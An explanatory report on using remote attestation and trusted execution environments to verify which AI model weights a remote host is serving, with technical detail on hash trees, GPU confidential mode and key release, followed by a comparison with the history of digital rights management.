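# Remote attestation for checking which AI model is running, and what the comparison with digital rights management shows

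## What it means to check which model a remote machine is running

A customer of an AI service sends a prompt, names the model that should answer it, and gets text back. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and together with its architecture they determine how it turns a prompt into text. The weights are on a machine the customer will never see, so the customer must trust that the service used the weights of the named model. Remote attestation replaces some of that trust with evidence. The machine sends signed measurements of its hardware and software to a remote party, who compares them with expected values.

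A simpler check is to ask the model what it is, but this works badly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put identity questions to four open models, 500 times each. The models gave at most a family name and a developer, and fewer than 5% of their answers about size or numerical precision were right. A dishonest service can also use hidden instructions to plant a false answer. When the researchers used such instructions to tell Google's, Mistral's and Alibaba's models that they were Meta's Llama, the test became much less accurate.

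This report refers to three parties. The developer trained the model and holds the original weights. The host physically holds and operates the machine that runs the model. The relying party is whoever wants to confirm what is running. This may be the customer, a developer that has licensed its weights to a cloud company, or a regulator that wants to know whether the version it approved is in use. One company can be both developer and host.

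### Why the served model may not be the approved one

The plainest reason for a host to serve a different model from the one it advertises is to save money. Quantisation means storing weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory and changes the model slightly. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 810 gigabytes, which is more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. At one byte each, they fit. A host that advertises the full version but serves the quantised one keeps the money it saves on hardware. Cai and colleagues call this model substitution, a term they also use for serving a smaller model from the same family or a model from another family. They also describe a more innocent form, in which a host under heavy load passes requests to a less busy variant.

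The cause can also be accidental. An old version can stay in service after the developer has replaced it, or an operator can load the wrong file or settings. In a deliberate attack, an intruder or the host itself may alter the weights, or a thief may run a stolen copy under another name. In the case of theft, the developer is the one who wants to know which model is running.

The companies' own accounts document some of this. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why its Claude models gave worse answers in August and early September of that year. From 5 August, a routing fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in load balancing. About 30% of the people who used the company's coding tool in that period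 had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Two other faults, a misconfiguration and a compiler bug, disrupted the step that picks each next word, so a few answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic attributed all of this to infrastructure, and nothing in its account suggests that the weights were wrong. It also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, which no customer could check. Even with full access to its own machines, the company took a month to get from the first fault to a fix.

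The pattern repeated in 2026. After six weeks of complaints about the same coding tool, Anthropic traced the problems to three changes in the product around the model, none of which affected the weights, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a real case in which a different model answered from the one requested. When automated monitors flagged a request to GPT-5.3-Codex as a possible cyberattack, OpenAI had the older and less capable GPT-5.2 answer it. The company disclosed the practice and recorded the responding model in its request logs. But at the time of writing, only a test version of one client displayed a notice, so a developer whose harmless work was flagged in any other client would have had to check the logs to find out.

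The problem is larger for open-weight models, which anyone may download and host. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, said in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that its K2 model performed inconsistently from one host to another and that customers had no easy way to check. Kimi's later *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traced a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings, which govern how a program picks words from the model's probabilities. Moonshot then compared outside hosts with its own service and found widespread differences. Moonshot sells access to that service, so it gains when rival hosts look worse. The differences also don't prove that anyone swapped the weights, because a host with a perfect copy and a bad setting would produce them too.

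### What the hardware can report

Attestation starts from the hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. Comparing hashes can't show that two files are nearly the same, so a lightly quantised copy of a model fails the comparison just as a different model would.

A measurement is a hash of software or configuration that the hardware records as the machine starts. Starting up happens in stages, and each stage measures the next one before handing over control. Code fixed in the chip measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the core of the operating system, and so on upwards. The chip folds each new hash m into a protected register R, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end:

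R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, and the final value depends on every stage and their order. A tampered bootloader therefore leaves a trace that later software can't erase. This makes the record tamper-evident, meaning that interference can be detected even if nothing prevents it.

This chain starts from the root of trust, the component and key, usually the chip maker's, on which all the signed evidence depends. No earlier component measures the root, so a relying party accepts it on the manufacturer's word.

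Measurements would be of little use if the host could rewrite the software after the chip had recorded it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by isolating an area in hardware so that the host's software cannot read or alter its contents. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that such hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. (RAND also uses "attestation" in a broader, different sense, for assurances about a model's fairness or performance.) Early TEEs had little memory and needed purpose-written programs. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that AMD and Intel now sell processors that support confidential virtual machines, which are TEEs that each hold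 a whole virtual computer with encrypted memory and run ordinary software. Large models also need graphics processors, which lie outside the main processor's protection. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode with its own keys and attestation, and the virtual machine can attach the H100's attestation report to its own.

### One exchange, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the roles in an attestation exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than a formal internet standard, and it does not define message formats. The attester is the machine being checked. The verifier appraises the attester's evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the machine's ability to measure and sign. Another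 party supplies the reference values, which are the approved hashes that the verifier compares with the reported ones. For an AI service, that party might be the developer or whoever built the serving software.

For the customer with a prompt to send, an exchange could run like this:

1. Long before the request, the chip maker fuses a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the keys with which that chip will sign. This is the endorsement. The developer gives the verifier its reference values.
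2. The host starts the machine, and the hardware records its measurements.
3. The customer's software asks for proof. The verifier picks a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and sends it to the machine.
4. The machine signs the measurements and the nonce together. The signed bundle is the evidence.
5. The verifier follows the certificates from the signature back to the chip maker, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
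6. The verifier signs an attestation result, which may be a bare yes or no or a detailed list. The customer's software applies its own policy to the result, then sends the prompt or withholds it.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, a host could save an accurate report on Monday, change the software on Tuesday, and keep presenting Monday's report. Each new challenge carries a new number, so the signature on an old report covers the wrong one. Birkholz and colleagues note that a matching nonce establishes only that the machine signed after the challenge was sent, and that the measured values may be much older. A server that started three weeks ago will answer today's challenge with a validly signed description of its state at startup.

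One party can hold more than one role; a customer, for example, may act as its own verifier. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to arrange the exchange. In the passport model, the machine obtains a signed result once and presents it to many relying parties. In the background-check model, each relying party forwards the machine's evidence to a verifier it trusts. In every arrangement, someone has to guard the reference values, because an attacker who can edit the approved list can pass the check without forging anything.

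### Four claims in one report

Even when the exchange succeeds, the conclusion that the named model wrote the answer rests on four claims, each with its own support: the hardware is genuine, the software is approved, the approved weights are loaded, and this answer came from those weights.

The certificates are evidence that the hardware is genuine only while the keys behind them stay safe. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds the hardware's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports of any measurement without having the chip.

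Matching measurements support the claim that the software is approved, but only for what the hardware measured. A launch setting can change the service without changing the report, unless the designers include that setting in the measurement. Gloria Z thinks these gaps are perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail, and cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI design by the security firm Trail of Bits that heavily emphasized them. Approved software can also have faults. Anthropic's own engineers deployed the code that exposed the August 2025 compiler bug, so its hash would presumably have been on the approved list, and attestation would have passed it.

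Verifying the machine and its serving software doesn't by itself show that the approved weights are loaded. The weights are a separate file, often hundreds of gigabytes, which the serving software typically reads after the machine has started. The report would be the same for any file the software accepts, unless the software also hashes the file and binds the hash to the report.

Even if a server holds exactly the right weights, a different server may have written the reply. Gloria Z describes a host that starts a second confidential virtual machine beside the attested one, with a different model in it; neither can see the other. The usual remedy is an encrypted channel that ends inside the attested environment, so nothing outside can read the prompt or write the reply. Even then, the software inside may pass the prompt along. In one of Gloria Z's examples, a user runs an AI assistant in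 a TEE on Amazon's cloud and correctly verifies that it is their exact software. The assistant then sends every prompt to Anthropic's Claude, which runs elsewhere.

### The comparison with digital rights management

Digital rights management (DRM) covers the technical measures that restrict what the holder of a copy of a work can do with it. A film company sells an encrypted film, licenses a player that contains the key, and relies on the player to show the film without releasing the file. But the customer has the player at home and can take it apart. Remote attestation puts the relying party in the film company's position, because the machine belongs to someone else, who may be the adversary. One of the uses that Birkholz and colleagues list is very close to DRM. A manufacturer wants to keep the machine-learning model in its devices secret from attackers, possibly including the customer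 who bought the device, so it releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the device has passed attestation. With a film in place of the model, this attestation-gated key release would be an ordinary copy-protection scheme. People therefore use DRM's record to forecast how remote attestation will fare, although they draw opposite lessons from it.

There are four positions on what attestation can do for AI models. Advocates say it can confirm which weights a machine has loaded, using chips already on sale. Sceptics argue from the history of DRM that whoever holds the machine will eventually defeat its protections. People who work on regulation and treaties tend to want attestation as one of several safeguards, so that it can be useful without being unbreakable. Others would rather test the outputs statistically, or check the computation by having someone redo it or prove it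 was done correctly.

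## The case that attestation can confirm which weights are loaded

Advocates of attestation concede that an ordinary report leaves out the weights, because the serving software reads them from disk after the processor has measured the machine. But they argue that at launch the processor can instead measure a rule that the machine will apply to everything it reads later.

### Tying the weights to the launch measurement

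Modelwrap is a working version of this idea from Tinfoil, which sells access to AI models that it runs inside TEEs. In February 2026, Tinfoil published the code and described the design in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*.

Modelwrap first downloads a fixed version of a model from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, and packs it into a read-only disk image. It then cuts the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. It groups these hashes into new blocks and hashes those, repeating the process until a single 32-byte root hash remains, which serves as a short commitment to the whole image. The result is a hash tree, or Merkle tree. Changing one bit of the weights changes the hash of its block and every hash above it, up to the root. The tree lets the machine check any single block as it needs it, whereas an ordinary hash of the whole file would reveal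 a change only after the machine had read the entire file.

Tinfoil's example is a model of 140 gigabytes:

140,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 4,096 bytes ≈ 34.2 million blocks

A hash takes up 32 bytes, so one 4-kilobyte block holds 128 hashes. That number is the tree's arity, meaning how many branches meet at each point. The 34.2 million hashes of the weights fill about 267,000 blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill 2,087 more, whose own hashes fill 17, and the hashes of the 17 fit into one. The hash of that last block is the root. The tree is therefore four levels deep and contains about 269,000 blocks, or 1.1 gigabytes, which adds roughly 0.8% to the 140 gigabytes of weights. The proportion barely depends on the size of the model, because each level is 1/128 the size of the one below it:

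1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.8%

The next step is to include the root hash in the launch measurement. When an operating system starts, its core, the kernel, receives a line of settings, which the processor measures along with the kernel. Tinfoil explains in its technical documentation that it keeps the root hash in a configuration file, together with the versions of the machine image and the serving software, and puts a hash of this file in the kernel's settings. The machine checks the file against that hash as it starts. A customer who finds the expected measurement in the signed report therefore knows which configuration file, and so which root hash, the machine used.

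A part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity then enforces the commitment. Whenever the serving software tries to read a block of weights, dm-verity hashes the block, follows its path up the tree, and compares the result with the root. The software gets the data only if they match, and otherwise gets an error. The serving software needs no changes, so Tinfoil can use the same public version as everyone else. Android phones have used dm-verity since 2013 to detect tampering with their system files.

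This blocks the obvious ways to cheat. If the host swaps the file, the reads fail. If it changes the root hash to match the new file, or installs a kernel without dm-verity, the measurement changes. The age of the measurement matters less than in the ordinary exchange. A report of a server's startup three weeks ago is still some evidence of which weights it reads today, because the kernel recorded in that report checks every later read.

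Tinfoil considered simpler methods. A developer can sign its model files, and a host can check the signature after downloading them, but a host that controls the disk can then alter the files. Putting the weights inside the measured machine image would work, but every model would need its own image, and Tinfoil wanted one image that could work with many models.

A matching root hash is most informative for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the same version, run Modelwrap and compare the hashes. If the weights are secret, a customer can see that the hash hasn't changed since last week, but only the developer, or an auditor with access to the file, can tell which model it belongs to. The check covers only what the serving software reads from disk. That software could convert the weights to a lower precision as it loads them, so the settings that control conversion must be measured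 too. Tinfoil's serving software takes its settings from the measured configuration file.

All the published performance figures for Modelwrap come from its vendor, Tinfoil, which tested it on three models, from 549 megabytes to 554 gigabytes. Preparing the largest, Moonshot's Kimi K2, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, which is done once per version. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the check. That was a worst case, in which every block had to come from the disk and pass through dm-verity. The delay ends once the weights are in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs), because the server no longer reads them from disk. The delay would therefore be a very small part of the running time for a server that loads a model once and runs it for days.

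### The GPU and the customer's connection

Nothing hashes the weights again after loading, so their integrity depends on the hardware keeping the host out of the CPU's and GPU's memory. This assumes that nobody physically defeats the hardware and that the chip makers are honest. An attestation report on the CPU alone would leave out the GPU, which does nearly all the computation.

Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protected area to the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the mode encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU and, on a server with several GPUs, the links between them. A remote party checks signed reports from both the processor and the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the chain of attestation passes.

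Companies arrange the joint check differently. On Tinfoil's machines, the software inside the confidential virtual machine checks each GPU during start-up and halts if one fails. The customer checks only the processor's report, which shows that the approved software is running, and relies on that software to have checked the GPUs. The Canadian model developer Cohere has the evidence for both chips checked against a policy. Its *Remote Attestation* explains the procedure for Model Vault Encrypted, a version of its hosting service that runs in TEEs. On machines with AMD processors, a program on the customer's side sends a fresh nonce, examines the processor's evidence itself, and uses an Nvidia service to compare the GPU's measurements with Nvidia's signed reference values. On machines with Intel processors, an Intel service appraises the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes.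 Birkholz and colleagues call the AMD arrangement the background-check model and the Intel arrangement the passport model.

The joint check also confirms that both chips have debugging turned off and that the GPU is in confidential mode. A valid manufacturer's certificate isn't enough, because a genuine chip with debugging turned on could give the host access to the protected memory.

Not every AI chip has such a mode. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a June 2025 design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes a fallback in which only the processor's TEE is allowed to communicate with an ordinary accelerator (a GPU or similar chip). The paper calls this approach "not airtight" because the data crosses from processor to accelerator unencrypted.

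The customer also needs to know that the attested machine is the one at the other end of the connection, and not a second virtual machine of the kind Gloria Z describes. Channel binding establishes this. The confidential virtual machine generates a pair of encryption keys when it starts. The private key never leaves the machine's protected memory, and the public key goes into the signed attestation evidence. The customer's software checks the evidence, compares the public key in it with the one the server is using, and sends nothing if they differ.

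Large services rarely connect a customer directly to the machine that holds the model. Tinfoil puts a router in between, which runs in its own TEE. The customer's software verifies the router, and the router verifies the model's machine before forwarding anything.

A badge on a web page is much weaker evidence than a check on the connection. Cohere's app displays a green shield beside each encrypted model, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers that the shield is informational, because nothing ties it to the connection that carries their requests. A program on the customer's side provides the protection by repeating the check for every session and refusing to connect if it fails. Cohere also attaches to every response an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check.

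Such checks mainly help the customer at the time. An auditor who reviews an answer months later needs a record. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format for a signed receipt that ties the model's identity to hashes of the input and output, along with details of the attestation. The proposal is an individual's draft submitted in July 2026, not an adopted standard. The receipt is only evidence from the machine being checked, so somebody still has to appraise it.

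### Public records of approved software

A host that supplies its own list of approved measurements can include a dishonest build, which will then pass the check. To address this, the builders publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file, bit for bit.

Publishing the source isn't enough without a reproducible build, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. If the developer builds the program that runs inside the TEE, the host and the customer can't be sure that the developer didn't add a function that leaks prompts. If the host builds it, the developer can't rule out a function that leaks the weights. With a reproducible build, it doesn't matter who compiles the program, because the others can compile it too and compare the results. Where a build isn't fully reproducible, they suggest using analysis tools to compare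 the finished program with its source. They also want developers to harden the build system and vet the third-party tools in it, because an attacker who gets into that system could put malicious code into a program that handles decrypted weights. The program that runs inside the TEE should contain as little third-party code as possible.

Tinfoil adds a public log. For each new version, an automated process on GitHub builds the machine image, calculates the measurements it should produce, signs them, and enters them in a log run by the Sigstore project. The log is append-only, so Tinfoil can't quietly remove or rewrite an entry. The customer's software compares the measurements from the live machine with the logged ones. Tinfoil could still release bad software, but there would be a public entry for outsiders to find, and Tinfoil couldn't secretly approve a special version for one customer.

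Cohere publishes its approved policies as signed releases and records them in the same project's log. Its list of measured items includes the firmware, the kernel, the serving software, the rules on which programs may run, and the GPU's firmware and driver, but no separate hash of the weights. A customer can therefore confirm that the approved software is running, but unless one of the measured images includes the weights, they have to trust that software to load the right model. Modelwrap shows that a provider can let customers verify the weights as well.

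### Releasing the weights only to an approved machine

A developer that places its weights on another company's machines also wants to stop that company from copying them. Attestation-gated key release is meant to prevent such copying, and it works much like a film licence.

Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* sets out a reference design. The developer supplies a hardened machine image and the encrypted model. The host starts the image on approved hardware, and the confidential virtual machine sends its attestation evidence to a key-release service. If the evidence satisfies the developer's policy, the service sends the key into the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights in protected memory. The host decides whether the machine runs, but it can't read the weights, the keys or the customers' prompts. Nvidia requires any component that can see unencrypted weights or prompts to be inside the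 attested area. That area includes the whole serving program.

The key that decrypts the weights has to reach the right machine without the host reading it. In the version that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the machine includes a temporary public key in its attestation document. The key server checks the document, then uses that public key to encrypt the decryption key before sending it. Only the attested machine has the matching private key, so the host can relay the message but can't decrypt it.

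How well the weights are protected depends heavily on where the key server runs. The most convenient choice is the key service of the cloud company that also runs the model. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account there could edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without attacking a TEE. Running the key server on the developer's own machine removes that risk, but the developer then has to secure the connection and write correct code for checking attestation documents, which is difficult. The key server can also run inside a TEE. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights, meant to withstand the most capable states, effectively require this.

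With key release, the developer knows which machines can decrypt its weights. A customer still can't be sure which weights produced an answer, because approved software might also load some other, unencrypted model. The software has to accept only the approved file, and the attestation report has to show that it does. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes attestation in both directions. The developer checks the machine before releasing the key, and the customer checks that the machine has the approved model and code before sending a prompt. For private models, Tinfoil offers a setup in which the developer encrypts the disk, gives the key only to the attested machine, and still uses the hash tree to check what the machine loads.

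Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper with Pattern Labs, sketches how a developer of large closed models might do this. The serving software at such a company changes constantly, and approving a new measurement for each change would be slow. Anthropic's design therefore puts only a small program, the loader, inside the trusted area. The loader decrypts data, passes it to the accelerator, and returns encrypted results. It does not depend on the model's architecture, so it seldom has to change. The rest of the serving software has no access to decrypted weights or prompts, so it can stay outside the trusted area, where engineers can alter it freely.

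The outside software still has to send the accelerator instructions, and a malicious program could make it leak the weights. The loader therefore runs only programs signed by a secure build server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it. A security chip measures the loader's start-up, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements are correct. A signature is a looser check than a hash because it shows that the company approved a program without identifying the exact program. An older version with a valid signature would presumably pass unless the loader also checked for older versions.

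This design had not been deployed. Anthropic called the post "just a sketch of our research" and thought it was too soon to say what features might follow, though it was working on an implementation. It acknowledged that methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator weren't yet well established, so in the meantime it would rely on its cloud providers to secure their buildings and the software that separates virtual machines. The design was meant to keep weights and prompts secret, and its stated aims did not include proving to a customer which Claude model had answered.

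### What confidential computing costs

If all this made a model much slower, few hosts would use it. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, not Nvidia, measured the effect on speed on a server with eight Nvidia Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with confidential mode on and with it off, using the same machine, disks and model files.

| Workload | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
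|---|---|
| One GPU, standard serving software, 8-billion-parameter model | 34–39% |
| One GPU, modified serving software, 72-billion-parameter model | about 1%, 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, long answers | about 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model, long answers | about 3% |
| Eight GPUs, same model, short answers | about 14% |

The loss of 34–39% on one GPU occurs because, in confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the server to copy each new piece of text back to the processor before it can start on the next. Normally the server makes that copy while the GPU works on the next piece.

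The commands that the processor sends to the GPU add a separate cost. Confidential mode encrypts them, which raises the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test with vLLM, a widely used serving program, the processor sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation. This predicts a delay of

185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

per step. The measured step went from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, an increase of 2.28. The close match is good evidence that the commands caused the delay in this test and that confidential mode didn't slow the GPU's arithmetic.

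It also suggests bundling many commands into one as a remedy. Another fix is to move the copying to a separate worker so that the GPU can carry on. With both in place, the loss on a single GPU nearly disappeared. But the copying fix wasn't yet standard in the common serving programs in June 2026, so a host that only turned on confidential mode could lose a third of its capacity.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs slowed those links by 10 to 18%, and software can't remove this slowdown. Most of the resulting delay occurs while the model reads the prompt, so it makes up a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long. With eight GPUs, the performance loss fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens (the word fragments that models generate) to between 1 and 4% for answers of 2,048 tokens.

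Loading slows down much more. Data reached the GPU at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second over the encrypted link, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 without encryption. At those rates, 140 gigabytes of weights would take between 14 and 40 seconds to reach a GPU instead of about 3. Like the delay from dm-verity, this delay ends once the weights have arrived. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine took, so their results can't be used to check Tinfoil's 80%.

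Their figures also cover only a single server. Confidential mode blocks the fast direct route between GPU memory on different servers, so data has to take a slower path through the processors. Some services read prompts on one server and write answers on another, which depends on fast transfers. Asad and Grunseid expect this split to be harder in confidential mode but give no numbers. The low single-digit overhead is therefore well supported for a model that fits on one well-tuned server, but it is an extrapolation for the largest commercial services.

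The overhead is still far smaller than that of cryptographic methods that keep data encrypted while the chip computes on it. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on serving language models from commonly available TEEs, cites one such system that produces about 0.2 tokens a second.

### Which services offer the evidence in late 2026

Most customers of the biggest AI services can't yet get any of this evidence. In *Beyond Training*, a September review of ways to govern AI models in use, Ansari (2026) compared the services' documentation as of 22 May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic documented no confidential inference. Google and Amazon sold confidential machines to cloud customers, but their model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock, didn't offer inference inside a TEE through the interfaces customers use. Ansari puts the technique two or three years from general readiness and blames the companies' product decisions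 more than missing technology.

A business can build attested inference on rented hardware. Google Cloud, for example, rents out confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs, and quotes the head of one customer, Vertebrae, on the need for signed attestation of both processor and GPU. This helps a company that hosts an open model itself, but not someone who buys answers from a closed model.

Among the large consumer services, Apple's Private Cloud Compute has gone furthest. Introduced in 2024, it handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The user's device will communicate only with servers running software that Apple has cryptographically approved. The system ran solely on Apple's own chips until June 2026, when Apple announced that it would extend the system to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute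 to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware used. For software components that an attacker could use to extract user data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so compromising one vendor wouldn't be enough to deceive the device. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* adds that the company doesn't rely on confidential computing alone and also applies its transparency rules to the host's software outside the virtual machine.

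Apple promised to publish all the software for inspection and to give security researchers access to live machines in a research mode. But the version on Google's servers was incomplete when Apple announced it, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) noted, and Apple planned to add the remaining protections gradually during summer testing. The system's five stated requirements concern privacy and control, such as keeping no user data after a request and giving administrators no special access, and none commits Apple to telling the user which model answered.

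Google's counterpart, Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025 and first served features on its Pixel 10 phones. The phone connects to a protected environment through attestation and encryption, and the servers in that environment also attest to one another. The models run on Google's own AI chips, TPUs, and Google claims in its technical brief only that their security is "comparable to a typical TEE". Outsiders can inspect less of this system than of Apple's. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the architecture, the encryption library and the relay that hides users' internet addresses, according to InfoQ (2025), but a design audit like this can't tell customers about the particular machine handling their request. *OpenPcc* calls the system's assurances difficult to verify, and Google's brief leaves further transparency and attestation to later releases, as TechInformed reported.

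Meta runs a similar system called Private Processing. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* counts Apple, Google and Meta as having such services in production, and guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably building them. The three companies built their services to assure users that nobody reads their data. The same machinery could carry a hash of the weights, and a company that already has the machinery could add one with comparatively little extra work.

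For now, customers who want evidence about the weights themselves must turn to specialists such as Tinfoil, and the quality of what these smaller companies provide varies. *Is private inference real yet?*, a researcher's page of live tests, records whether providers' attestation responds. In its results for one provider, Venice, a model with encryption in its name had no attestation available, and requests about another model timed out after 60 seconds. The page also lists known weaknesses that can remain even when a provider passes every test.

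## The case from digital rights management that whoever holds the machine wins

Modelwrap and attestation-gated key release both assume that a chip can keep a secret from whoever has it in their server racks. Sceptics base their case on what happened when film studios, record companies and broadcasters made the same assumption about equipment in their customers' homes.

### How a player gets the key to a film

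A studio encrypts a film once, with a single content key, and can give every customer the same encrypted file with a different licence. Ross Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, describes how Microsoft's Windows Media system worked. The customer's player generated a pair of keys, and a licence server issued a licence containing the material for the content key and the rules of use, such as how many times the customer could play the file. The server encrypted the licence with the player's public key, so a copy was useless on another machine.

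Stricter systems also check the player before they release anything. The full sequence is roughly this:

1. Before a device goes on sale, the body that runs the scheme gives the maker secret keys and a certificate, on condition that the design follows the scheme's rules. For Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K disc format, this body is AACS LA. On a PC it has to certify even the disc drive, according to GNU's *UHD Blu-ray Denies Your Freedom*, a page that campaigns against the format.
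2. When the customer presses play, the device presents its certificate. If the hardware supports remote attestation, the player also sends evidence that nobody has altered its software.
3. If the check succeeds, the player receives the content key in a form that only it can decrypt.
4. The player decrypts the film in protected memory, applies the rules, and sends the picture to the screen over an encrypted link.

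Encryption normally keeps third parties from reading what a sender tells a recipient. In digital rights management (DRM), the recipient is the person the sender wants to restrict. Someone who buys a film, for example, has both the encrypted film and a player with the key hidden inside it. They can try to extract the key in private for as long as they like, and buy another player if they damage the first.

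On a PC, the customer also controls the operating system. Hobbyists in the 1980s ran copy-protected programs in a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program's instructions, and removed the copy-protection checks. Software makers then tried to scramble their code so that nobody could follow it. In the 1990s, Intel paid Anderson's group at Cambridge to spend two weeks attacking a prototype DVD player program protected in this way. The group got about halfway, and Intel told its customers that Cambridge couldn't break it. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, later broke it after a month's work, so the two-week test had been weak evidence that the code could withstand an owner with more time.

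### From one extracted copy to everybody's copy

In 2002, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, explained why a single owner like Johansen could matter so much. All four authors worked at Microsoft, which was selling DRM at the time, though they wrote in their own names. By "darknet" they meant all the networks and technologies that people use to share digital content, from file-sharing services to discs passed between friends. They made three assumptions:

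- Some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
- Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link the users to one another.

The assumption that somebody will always extract the work is easier to accept once one considers the numbers. Suppose that each of N buyers independently has a chance p of extracting a film. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

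1 − (1 − p)^N

If one buyer in 100,000 has the skill and patience to break a film's copy protection, and a million people buy the film, the chance that at least one of them breaks it is 99.995%. (These figures are invented for illustration.) The successful buyer shares the film, and others pass it on without having to break anything themselves. The protection can therefore stop 999,990 buyers out of a million and still fail to keep the film from being shared.

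Biddle and colleagues also distinguished systems by how far one break spreads. They called a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if what an attacker learns from one player lets them break all the others, and strong if each player needs its own attack. A strong system limits the damage, but one broken player can still decrypt every film it has a licence to play.

How much a leak harms the seller depends on how quickly and widely copies spread. Even sophisticated DRM would be useless if copies reached every interested person instantly, but weak DRM would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups. The law can therefore help by slowing the spread. Napster, the first big music-sharing service, left the songs on its users' computers but kept the search index on its own, which gave the record companies' lawyers a single target. Biddle and colleagues expected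 sharing to survive such lawsuits, because groups of friends overlap and popular titles would pass quickly from one group to the next.

"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" concluded that sellers would have to compete with the darknet on convenience and price. Stronger protection could even lose sellers money, because a song that plays only on approved devices is worth less to an honest buyer than a free, unprotected copy, so the protection drives away some people who were willing to pay.

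Near the beginning, the paper limits its argument to works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, leaving out military, industrial and personal secrets. With ten holders instead of a million, the formula above gives a probability of about 0.01%. This matters for AI because a developer may license its weights to only a few hosts. But a cloud company's engineers would have a far better chance of extracting a secret than the average film buyer, so the same p can't be used for both.

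### The dispute over trusted computing

Hardware might hide a key from a PC's owner even if software couldn't. In the early 2000s, Microsoft, Intel and other large companies formed an alliance, later called the Trusted Computing Group, to design a security chip for ordinary computers. Microsoft planned an operating system project, first called Palladium, around such hardware. Anderson describes the alliance as an attempt to build DRM into the PC. But Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) reported that members told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, in October 2002 that trusted computing was a general-purpose technology and that they had not built it for DRM.

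Seth Schoen, the EFF's staff technologist, thought most of the design would help users. In *Trusted Computing* (2003), he approved of isolating programs' memory from one another, protecting what a person types from spying software, and storing keys so that only the right program on the right machine could use them. He objected to remote attestation. A report that the software has changed looks the same whether a virus or the owner changed it, so attestation can protect a computer from its owner as easily as from a virus.

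Schoen's examples were mostly about web browsing and file sharing. Some banks said their websites worked only with Microsoft's browser, and people with other browsers got in by making them identify themselves as Microsoft's. A bank that demanded attestation could shut those people out. The programmers of Samba, a free program, worked out Microsoft's protocol for themselves so that other systems could exchange files with Windows machines. With attestation, Microsoft could block its software from exchanging files with Samba. Schoen thought DRM needed attestation most of all, because a customer can substitute a player that ignores the rules unless the seller can check the player before sending the film.

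Supporters answered that attestation was voluntary, since an owner could decline to send a report or turn the chip off. Schoen replied that this choice would mean little once services that people needed began refusing anyone who declined.

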